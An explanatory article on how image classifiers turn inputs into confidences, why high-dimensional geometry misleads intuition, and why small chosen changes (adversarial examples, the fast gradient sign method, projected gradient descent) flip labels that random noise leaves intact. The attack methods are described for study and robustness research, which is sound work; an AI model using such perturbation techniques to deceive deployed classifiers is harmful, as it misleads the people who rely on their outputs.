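# High-dimensional geometry and false confidence in neural network decisions

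## How does a neural network reach a decision and a confidence?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Given an input such as a photograph, it produces a label ("dog") and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the probability that the label is right. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines how the network sorts inputs. Engineers fit these weights to correctly labeled examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand.

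In geometric terms, every possible input to a classifier is a point in a space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one per label. The space has thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from drawings on paper carry over to it poorly. Researchers usually discuss two failures in these terms: a tiny, deliberate change to an image can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and an image unlike anything in the training data can still receive a confident label. Most of the exact results concern image classifiers.

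### From pixels to logits

CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs. It has ten classes (airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes an array of 3,072 numbers (Stanford CS231n lecture slides, 2025). Scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of one point in a space with 3,072 axes, called the input space. A photograph of a horse is one point in this space, a slightly brighter copy is another point close by, and a square of television static is also a point.

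A network turns such a point into ten scores through a series of layers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write one common kind of layer as max(0, W*x* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming list of numbers, W a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. Each unit in the layer, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and its constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.5, incoming values of 0.6 and 0.3 give an output of 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. Incoming values of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.9, so the unit outputs 0. The output of each layer is the input of the next. The last layer usually leaves out the zeroing step and outputs one raw score, or logit, per class.

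Without the zeroing, all the layers would reduce to a single multiplication, and the network would be a linear classifier, which lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe as "hyperplanes cutting up space". The zeroing lets the network's slope change at the boundaries between regions of input space where different units are at zero. The network is still linear within each region, but the function as a whole can bend a great deal.

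### From logits to a confidence

Logits can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. A course page from Calvin University gives the recipe in plain words: first make sure the scores are not negative, then make sure they add up to 1. For logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ the probability of class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

The Georgia Tech slides use an example with three classes, whose scores go through softmax as follows.

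| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.130 |
| Car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.869 |
| Frog | −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The decision is the class with the largest logit, "car", and the confidence is the largest probability, 87 per cent. Nothing in the arithmetic prevents the network from being wrong with 87 per cent confidence, as it would be if the photograph showed a cat.

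The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits does not change any probability. Doubling all three keeps the answer at "car" but raises the confidence from 87 to 98 per cent. So the confidence measures how far the top logit is above the others, on a scale set by training.

### Regions, boundaries and margins

A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same label. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the top two logits are equal. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes *i* and *j* as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. Equal logits give equal probabilities, so confidence on the boundary cannot exceed 50 per cent. An image classified with 99 per cent confidence must therefore lie away from the boundary, but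 the confidence alone is not enough to work out how far.

An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. Some papers use the same word for the gap between the two largest logits, which is a different quantity. In the example above, the gap is 5.1 − 3.2 = 1.9. Calculating it takes only the network's output, whereas finding the distance takes a search through input space.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove an inequality that connects the gap between the top two logits to how far the input must move before the label can flip. For a flip, the leading logit must fall and a rival must rise by enough, between them, to close the gap. The shortest way to close it is to change both logits equally. If "car" leads "cat" by 1.9, "car" drops by 0.95 and "cat" rises by 0.95, which moves the list of logits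 a straight-line distance of about 1.34, the gap divided by √2. No shorter movement can flip the label. If a change of length ε in the input can never move the logits by more than *L* times ε, then a gap larger than √2·*L*·ε rules out any flip within distance ε. When *L* is large, a small change in the input may move the logits a long way, so an image can have a large gap and high confidence and still be right next to a boundary.

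A two-dimensional drawing gives a limited picture of a network's decision regions. Paiton and colleagues note that projecting 3,072 dimensions onto a page can put separate points on the same spot and distorts the distances between points. A flat slice through the space preserves the distances between the points in it, but it contains only two directions out of 3,072.

### Measuring a small change

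The literature mostly uses two norms to measure how small a change to an input is. Suppose someone adds 2/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, which is two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The L-infinity norm of this change is its largest single coordinate, 2/255, or about 0.008. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared entries, which is about 0.43. A change with the same L2 norm could instead shift a single number by 0.43, nearly half of the full range, and leave a visible coloured dot. Its L-infinity norm would also be 0.43, more than fifty times that of the change spread over the whole image.

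Neither distance measure captures what a person notices. Slides for Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643* show three different alterations of one photograph, all at the same L2 distance from the original. The L2 size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on a network. Kalita and Singh took four networks pretrained on another image collection, trained a new last layer for each on CIFAR-10, and applied mild everyday changes to the images. Saving an image as a JPEG file moved it about half as far, in L2 norm, as making it 10 per cent brighter, yet it changed 21.7 per cent of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8 per cent for brightening.

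### Three questions behind one number

People often take a single confidence figure as the answer to three different questions:

- How often are answers with this confidence right?
- Does the input resemble the training data?
- Would a small change to the input alter the answer?

Training on labelled examples directly addresses only how often the answers are right. The usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 2.04 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.14 if it shows a car. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) restates the standard theoretical result that, given enough capacity and training, the outputs approach the true probability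 of each label given the input.

Real training can stop well short of that ideal. Kalita and Singh fitted two output layers to the same underlying network. The fully trained one was right on 92.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.3 per cent. They stopped training the other after 50 steps, and it was right on 79.3 per cent with an average confidence of 25.5 per cent. Agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers is called calibration, and softmax alone does not provide it.

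Confidence is better at ranking answers. Kalita and Singh tested fourteen networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time. This percentage is the AUROC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms), and chance would give 50 per cent.

The average loss that training reduces does not include images from other sources or the worst altered copy of each training image. We should not expect one remedy to fix both omissions. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a guarantee against attack may need a threat model, which states what changes an attacker can make, and that studying how data shift naturally does not supply one.

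### A house number among the animals

When a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given a photograph of a house number, none of its ten classes fits. The ten probabilities must still add up to 1, so some animal or vehicle gets the highest probability. Low confidence would be sensible, but the training objective never rewarded it for house numbers because the training set contained none. An input like this, from a different source than the training data, is called out-of-distribution.

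A network's confidence tends to drop on unfamiliar images. Kalita and Singh tested their fourteen networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on photographed house numbers from the SVHN collection. When one image from each set was paired at random, the house number had the lower confidence in 89 per cent of pairs. The figure was 85 per cent for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other kinds of object. Confidence therefore carries some information about familiarity, as a by-product of learning to tell ten classes apart.

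Many researchers judge the classifier's output more harshly than these figures would suggest. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects their criticisms, including a 2019 statement by Hein and colleagues that the output cannot identify inputs far from the training data. This is compatible with the figures, because the house-number images are still photographs of the everyday world. Other inputs can be much further from the training data, including images built to produce high confidence.

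A model's confidence is also a less reliable measure of its accuracy on unfamiliar questions. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports on ten language models trained to predict their own accuracy. Their predictions followed their true accuracy on test questions similar to at least one training question. On questions unlike any in the training set, the predictions instead followed the consistency of the models' answers, which can be high even when the answers are wrong.

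### The discovery of 2013

According to Szegedy and colleagues, most people in the field once assumed that a good network would keep giving the correct class a high probability within some small radius of a training image. An imperceptible change to a picture of a bus leaves it a picture of a bus, so the label should not change.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* tested the assumption that a very small change to an image does not change the label a network gives it. The test held the network's weights fixed and adjusted the image, whereas training adjusts the weights. For an image *x*, it looked for the change *r* with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network give *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so the paper used an approximation that minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for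 not yet having reached the chosen label. It then searched for the balance between the two at which the image only just receives that label.

The method worked on every image they tried. They altered a varied set of photographs until AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 256. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Paiton and colleagues trace the modern study of these attacks to this paper and to work by Biggio and colleagues from the same year.

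The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misread only 1.64 per cent of the test images. A typical change of 0.058 per pixel, aimed at that network, made it misread every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, which is larger, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 5 per cent. Even at 1.0, where a person can hardly read the digits, the network labelled about half of the images correctly.

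Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised to find that networks trained on entirely different images had weak spots in some of the same directions, which suggests that these weak spots are not all accidents of a single training run. They split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common, trained networks on each half, and tested each network on adversarial examples made for the others. At their original size, the adversarial changes carried over only slightly between halves. A network trained on the other half misread 5.9 per cent of the altered images, compared with 2.4 per cent of images with random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of that size.

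A classifier with no hidden layers, which applies softmax to a weighted sum of the pixels, failed on every training image at an average change of 0.062, so depth alone did not cause the failures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that people had often treated the discovery as a flaw specific to deep networks, even though linear classifiers share it.

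Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a change passing through it. These limits range from 2.75 to 11. Multiplied over the eight layers, leaving out the normalisation steps in between, they give an upper limit of roughly 790,000 for the quantity *L* above. With an *L* of that size, a logit gap of 10 guarantees a safe distance of only about 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large upper limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out. They guessed that the examples come from extremely rare "pockets" scattered densely through input space, and said that they did not really understand how often these occur. Paiton and colleagues have since measured the boundary around test images and reject the idea that the examples are isolated.

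More than a decade later, a network's confidence is still no help against an attack of this kind. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, a standard method that moves an image step by step in the direction that most increases the loss, while changing each pixel value by no more than a fixed limit. With a limit of 4/255, it changed the label on 98 per cent of attempts against four of their CIFAR-10 networks, so high confidence on the original image can have protected very few of them. Across all fourteen networks, when an attacked image was paired at random with an untouched one, the attacked image had the higher confidence in 63 per cent of pairs at a limit of 2/255 and in almost 98 per cent at 8/255.

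## What changes when a space has thousands of dimensions?

Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan warn in their textbook *Foundations of Data Science* (2020) that intuition from two or three dimensions "can be surprisingly off the mark" in high dimensions. People tend to picture a decision region, for example, as a patch on a page, with training images scattered through it and the boundary some way off. Four such intuitions matter for classifiers, and a few lines of arithmetic show how each one fails almost completely in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube with sides of length 1.

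### Volume lies near the surface

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball to 99 per cent of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.99 once for every dimension, leaving 0.99^d of the volume in *d* dimensions. The outer 1 per cent of the radius therefore holds 1 − 0.99^d of the volume. For *d* = 3 this is 3 per cent, and for *d* = 3,072 it is everything except about 4 parts in 100 trillion. An outer shell that holds half the volume takes up 21 per cent of the radius in three dimensions, but only 0.02 per cent in 3,072.

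The same calculation applies to the cube of possible images, where the reason is easier to see. A point is deep inside the cube only if every coordinate is well away from 0 and 1. If a computer picks each pixel value at random, each has a 1 per cent chance of landing within 0.005 of 0 or 1. About 31 of the 3,072 values will do so in a typical image, and the chance that none does is again about 4 in 100 trillion. Being near the surface is therefore a weaker property than it sounds, because one extreme coordinate out of thousands is enough.

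Most of the cube's volume is also far from its centre. The largest ball that fits inside a cube takes up 52 per cent of the volume in three dimensions, but only about one part in 10^4390 in 3,072 dimensions. Almost all the remaining volume is in the corners.

### Random samples avoid the centre

A standard Gaussian sample is a point whose coordinates are independent draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In thousands of dimensions, a typical sample lies far from the origin, even though samples plotted in two dimensions form a round cloud that is densest there.

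The squared distance from the centre is the sum of the *d* squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean *d* and standard deviation √(2*d*). For *d* = 3,072, the squared distance has mean 3,072 and standard deviation 78, and the distance itself is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Almost all samples therefore lie in a thin shell at about that distance. The share of samples within half of √*d* of the centre falls from 14 per cent in three dimensions to fewer than one in 10^400 in 3,072 dimensions.

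The probability density is still highest at the centre, where it is about 10^667 times higher than in the shell, but most samples fall in the shell because it has so much more volume. Methods that use a model's density to judge how familiar an input is have to account for typical samples lying far from the point of highest density.

The shell also limits what random noise can reveal about a classifier. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image moves the image by about 5.5, give or take 0.07. Repeating the test a million times samples only that shell and leaves all the nearer points untested, even though the change to each pixel looks small.

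### Random directions are almost perpendicular

Two arrows drawn at random on paper can meet at any angle. The cosine of the angle is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To find its typical size in *d* dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one arrow points along the first axis. If the other arrow has length 1, the cosine is that arrow's first coordinate. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*d*, which is 0.58 for three dimensions and 0.018 for 3,072.

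In three dimensions, about 9 per cent of random pairs of directions are within 5 degrees of perpendicular. In 3,072 dimensions, all but one or two pairs in a million are. A high-dimensional space can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes. In three dimensions, at most three directions can all be within 10 degrees of perpendicular to one another, but in 3,072 dimensions one could draw a billion directions at random and expect every pair to be that close to perpendicular.

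In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step moves very little in any direction chosen beforehand. A step of length 1 typically moves about 0.018 in that direction, so random noise has to be about 55 times longer than a change aimed that way to move equally far along it. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did much less damage than smaller changes chosen to mislead the network.

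### Random points are almost equally far apart

Points scattered over a page have near neighbours and distant ones, but points chosen at random in a unit cube with thousands of dimensions are nearly all about the same distance apart. On each axis, the squared difference between two independent uniform values averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two points in *d* dimensions averages *d*/6. For 3,072 dimensions this is 512, which gives a distance of about 22.6. The standard deviation of the distance is only 0.24, or about 1 per cent.

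Suppose a training set had 50,000 such points, the number of training images in CIFAR-10. The training point nearest to a new random point would be roughly 21.7 away, and the furthest roughly 23.6. With distances this similar, a rule that labels an input by its nearest neighbour would have very little information to use.

### Concentration of measure

The last three effects have the same cause. Each quantity comes from a sum of many independent contributions, whose random variations partly cancel. The total can grow in proportion to *d*, while its fluctuation grows only in proportion to √*d*.

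| Quantity (mean ± standard deviation) | 3 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of a standard Gaussian sample from the centre | 1.60 ± 0.67 | 55.4 ± 0.71 |
| Cosine between two random directions | 0 ± 0.58 | 0 ± 0.018 |
| Distance between two random points in the unit cube | 0.66 ± 0.25 | 22.6 ± 0.24 |

Mathematicians call the general effect concentration of measure, "measure" being the technical word for an assignment of volume or probability to sets. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, express it through the concentration function:

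α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(*A*_ε) : μ(*A*) ≥ 1/2 }.

Here μ(*A*) is the probability of a set *A*, and *A*_ε is the set of all points within distance ε of *A*. The function α(ε) measures how much probability remains outside *A*_ε when *A* holds at least half of the probability, and "sup" means the worst case over all such sets. When α(ε) is tiny for a small ε, almost every point lies close to any given set of that size, whatever its shape. In many high-dimensional spaces, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows.

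On a sphere, the worst set is a hemisphere. If *A* is the southern half, enlarging it adds a band just north of the equator, and α(ε) is the share of the sphere north of that band. The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* prove a similar limit for a solid ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, which has nearly all its volume close to the surface when *d* is large. For any *c* of at least 1, at most (2/*c*)·exp(−*c*²/2) of the volume lies further than *c*/√(*d* − 1) from the plane of the equator. With *c* = 5 and *d* = 3,072, at most 1.5 millionths of the volume is more than 0.09 from that plane, compared with 87 per cent in three dimensions.

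The argument doesn't depend on where the north pole is, so almost every point lies close to whichever equator one picks. On a globe, two equators cross at only two places, so few points are near both. A point is near an equator when its coordinate along the axis through the poles is small. In 3,072 dimensions, a point on the unit sphere has a typical coordinate of 0.018, so it can easily be near all 3,072 equators that belong to the coordinate axes. No point is near every possible equator, since each point is the pole of one, but extremely few points are far from any given equator.

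If a classifier misclassified half of such a sphere, almost every correctly classified point would be within 0.09 of a misclassified one. Several theorems about adversarial examples extend this reasoning to much smaller sets of misclassified points.

### Real images are not random points

Concentration depends on how the data are distributed, so having many coordinates does not guarantee it. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so their contributions to a distance are far from independent, and variations in those contributions cancel much less than independent ones would.

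Distances between CIFAR-10 images vary far more than distances between random points. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distances between the training images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two images are 19.0 apart on average, not far below the 22.6 for random points. But the closest pair is only 2.7 apart and the most distant pair is 53.4 apart, close to the cube's full diagonal of 55.4. The distance between two random points would almost never differ from the average by more than about 1.5.

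Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied the same question by measuring volume. They used photographs at several resolutions and fitted a box around each class, lined up with the directions in which that class varies. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the volumes correspond to a typical side of about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 by 96 pixels. The typical side is a geometric mean, the side of an equal-sided box with the same volume. The shrinking sides show that the classes get thinner as pixels are added. A tiny volume alone would not show this, because any box with sides of 0.45 has a negligible volume in 3,072 dimensions.

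These boxes probably understate the true spread of each class. The measurement needs more images than dimensions, but the seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added flipped, cropped and filtered copies. Even so, applying results proved for points spread evenly over a cube to photographs requires further argument.

### Inside and outside the training data

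Many accounts of machine learning distinguish interpolation, which fills the gaps between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them. By this distinction, a network should be safe between its training images and unsafe outside them. Testing this idea requires a definition of "between", and the usual one uses the convex hull.

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images includes the halfway blend of any two images and the average of them all. When there are fewer points than dimensions, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and a new point almost never falls inside it, as *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) observes. CIFAR-10 has sixteen times as many training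 images as dimensions, so this reason does not apply to it.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. It cites a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball. As the dimension *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero if the training set has fewer than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points, which is about 10^13 for 100 dimensions and 10^459 for 3,072.

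In 100 dimensions, a new point drawn at random from a ball almost always lies outside the convex hull of the training points. If the ball has radius 1 and the new point is 0.9 from the centre, a flat cut through the point, at right angles to the line from the centre, slices off a small cap. If every training point is on the centre's side of the cut, so is the whole hull, and the new point is outside it. In three dimensions the cap holds 0.7 per cent of the ball's volume, so about 360 of 50,000 random training points would land there. In 100 dimensions the cap holds less than 10^−36 of the volume, so a training set of any realistic size leaves it empty. Almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is further than 0.9 from the centre, so the same argument applies to almost every new point.

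The problem can persist even though photographs lie near a data manifold, a much thinner set than the cube. Balestriero and colleagues sampled artificial data from a bent curve that winds through a space with many dimensions. The number of samples needed to enclose a new point grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve, although the curve itself stayed one-dimensional. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses a circle to illustrate the problem. However densely one samples the circle, a new point on it falls outside the hull of the others, because the hull's edges are straight lines between neighbouring samples.

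Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. They cut out central patches and, separately, shrank whole images to a few values. The share of test images inside the training hull fell roughly exponentially with the number of values kept. They stopped at 147 values, about 5 per cent of a CIFAR image, but did not need to go further. An image whose patch is outside the hull of the training patches must also be outside the full hull, because if a weighted average of training images reproduced the whole image, the same weights would reproduce the patch.

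The network's own processing does not bring the images inside the hull either. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that ResNet18, an 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet, computes just before its final scores. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many test images were inside the hull.

| Test images inside the training hull | 10 numbers kept | 20 numbers kept | 30 numbers kept |
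|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can make points look enclosed by other points when they are not. In any number of dimensions, no corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the other corners, which is the smallest convex shape containing them. Yet when Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of higher-dimensional cubes using eight popular methods for showing data in two dimensions, all eight placed some corners among the others, as if they were enclosed.

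### How far outside?

Earlier in 2021, Yousefzadeh measured how far test images lie outside the hull of the training images. For each test image, he searched for the weighted average of training images closest to it in L2 distance. All the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside the hull. For CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from 1 to 27 per cent of the hull's diameter and averaged 10 per cent, or about 5.3 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This average is much larger than the changes that make adversarial examples, but much smaller than the average distance of 19.0 between two training images. Closing the gap visibly altered the object in the picture. Yousefzadeh calls the task extrapolation "to a moderate degree".

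Random images lie further from the hull than real test images do, but by a factor of three at most. Yousefzadeh reports that shuffling the pixel values put the test images "orders of magnitude" further from the hull, and that purely random pixel values put them further still. An increase is plausible, but it cannot be that large. A random point in the cube is about 16 from the centre, and the hull of 50,000 random points reaches almost exactly to the centre, because their average is there. So the gap for random images can be at most about 16, three times the average for real ones.

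Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied to Balestriero and colleagues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He accepted their result about the hull in high dimensions but thought it described the wrong space. For example, a new point on a circle is outside the hull of the old points, but if the circle is cut open and straightened into a line, the new point lies between two old ones. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then straightened out their activity with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images.

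The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that hull membership measures little besides dimension. With tens of thousands of training images, the hull encloses nearly everything in four or eight dimensions and almost nothing in a few dozen, even though the network and its accuracy are the same.

In Bonnasse-Gahot's other, more useful experiment, he kept 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images inside the hull and let him compare the two halves. Distance to the nearest training image predicted the network's errors much better than hull membership did. The network was more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it usually classified images just outside the hull correctly if they were close to a training image. The pattern held for most of his networks and ways of measuring distance, with exceptions among the weakest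 CIFAR-10 networks.

### What "far from the training data" cannot mean

The convex hull of the training data does not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images, yet good networks classify more than 90% of them correctly. The average of all the training images lies inside the hull by definition, but it is a blur that belongs to none of the ten classes.

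A large pixel distance from the typical training image cannot define "out-of-distribution" either. An image of pure static is about 21 from a typical CIFAR-10 training image, barely more than the 19.0 between two training images. Yousefzadeh points out that changing the background of a cat photograph, or moving the cat across the frame, also shifts the image far in pixel space. He concludes that it is hard to draw an exact line outside the hull where out-of-distribution images begin.

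The most promising of these measures is the distance between the network's internal activity for an input and its activity for the nearest training examples. But Bonnasse-Gahot tested it on ordinary test images from the same two collections. A network that has learned only to separate ten kinds of animal and vehicle may respond to an image of a house number with much the same internal activity as it does to one of its training images. The distance would then be small even though the input is unlike any in the training set.

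## How close is the decision boundary, and in how many directions?

An image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, bears more directly on how a network will classify it than its distance from the training data, which is a poor guide. A change that crosses the boundary changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues found that small changes chosen to cause misclassification produced far more errors than heavy random noise, and a short calculation accounts for much of the difference.

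### Small changes add up

Take a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, that decides by a linear score

*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d,

where *x* is the image, *w* is a list of weights and a positive score means "cat". An attacker may change each number in the image by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. All *d* changes then push the score the same way, and it falls by

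ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*_d|) = ε‖*w*‖₁.

If coin flips decide whether each number goes up or down by ε, most of the contributions cancel. The score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

ε√(*w*₁² + … + *w*_d²) = ε‖*w*‖₂.

For a CIFAR-10 image, *d* is 3,072. If every weight is 1 or −1 and ε is 8/255, the chosen change moves the score by about 96 and the random one by about 1.7, a ratio of √3,072, or about 55. The two changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms and differ only in their signs.

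Whether a shift of 96 flips the label depends on the starting score. If the signs of the weights and the pixel values are all random, the score is typically about 32 away from zero. Changing each number by 0.0104, less than three brightness levels out of 256, is enough to bring the score to zero if each change is chosen to push it that way. Random changes of the same size move the score by about 0.6.

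The size of the gap depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If only one weight is nonzero, ‖*w*‖₁ equals ‖*w*‖₂ and the attacker gains nothing from choosing the other signs. For changes of a fixed L2 length, the gap is √*d* regardless of the weights, because the best change points along *w* and a random one is nearly perpendicular to it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014 and built an attack on it, the fast gradient sign method. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of *w*. It measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the image increases. The method calculates the gradient once and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A single step can work only if the slope at the original image still roughly holds some distance away, so the method's success suggests that networks are close to linear near their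 inputs.

### What local linearity leaves unexplained

The calculation explains why chosen changes do more than random ones, but not why such small ones succeed. Evidence for the right class also adds up over the pixels. If every number in a cat photograph is 0.1 away from the dividing point in the direction that raises the cat score, the total score is about 307, and the photograph is still classified as a cat after a shift of 96. Adding more pixels of the same kind increases the score and the attacker's shift in the same proportion. A linear classifier is fragile only when its inputs line up with its weights much less closely than the attacker's change does, and the number of dimensions does not determine whether that happens.

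The calculation also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved something close to this for networks with a fixed number of layers and weights drawn at random from a bell curve. For any given input, there is very probably a step along the gradient that reverses the sign of the network's output and is no longer than a constant times the input's length divided by √*d*. Random linear scores behave the same way. In the example above, the image is about 32 long, and a step of about 0.58 along *w* brings its score to zero.

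The proof first shows that the output at a typical input is small compared with the slope multiplied by the input's length, so a short step would reach the decision boundary if the slope stayed constant. It then shows that the slope stays nearly constant over that step. A ReLU network's slope jumps whenever a unit switches between zero and positive, but in a wide layer few units are close enough to their switching point to flip during so short a step, so the jumps barely change the overall slope. The narrowest layer up to a given point in the network largely determines how sensitive that part can be.

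The theorem describes a trend as layers get wider, and its constants are too large to be useful for networks of ordinary size. The proof assumes that the input and every layer have at least (*C*ℓ log *d*_max)^(240ℓ) numbers, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, *d*_max the width of the widest and *C* an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, *C* = 1 and *d*_max = 3,072, that minimum is more than 10^200. Bartlett and colleagues also show that a random network whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension computes an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples. They do not know what happens at depths between those and the ones the theorem covers, or whether training preserves the near-linearity.

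Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the fault to correct. Bartlett and colleagues cite work by Madry and colleagues that treats linearity as a cause of vulnerability and tries to remove it through training. They also cite work by Qin and colleagues that makes networks harder to attack while keeping them locally linear. Linearity makes an attack easy to find, but a nearly linear network can still be robust if its slope is gentle enough compared with its score, because the attack then has to move the input further.

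### Why random testing misses a nearby boundary

A tester who doesn't know where the boundary lies might add random noise to an image thousands of times and count how often the label changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how badly this works. They place a flat boundary at distance ε from the image and draw random points from a ball of radius δ around it. The chance that one of these points lies beyond the boundary is at most

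½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2)

in *n* dimensions. The formula has a simple geometric reason. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball, of radius √(δ² − ε²), and in thousands of dimensions a slightly smaller ball has almost none of the volume. For *n* = 3,072, noise five times as long as the shortest attack crosses the boundary fewer than once in 10^27 tries. At ten times the length, the limit is about one in 10 million.

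In another of their models, a classifier is accurate, easy to attack and apparently stable on the same dataset. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1, and the classifier divides them with a plane halfway between the centres. In one example, the centres are 0.2 apart in 3,072 dimensions and each class is spread evenly through its ball. Two such discs on a page would overlap almost completely. By Sutton and colleagues' formulas, however, the classifier is wrong on at most about one point in 10 million, because nearly all of each ball lies close to the slice through its centre parallel to the dividing plane. Nearly every point is therefore about 0.1 from the dividing plane, and a change of length 0.2 directly towards it flips the classification of almost all of them. A random change of the same length flips at most about 2 in 100,000. A single fixed change can also work for nearly every point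 in a class, since they all have to move in the same direction.

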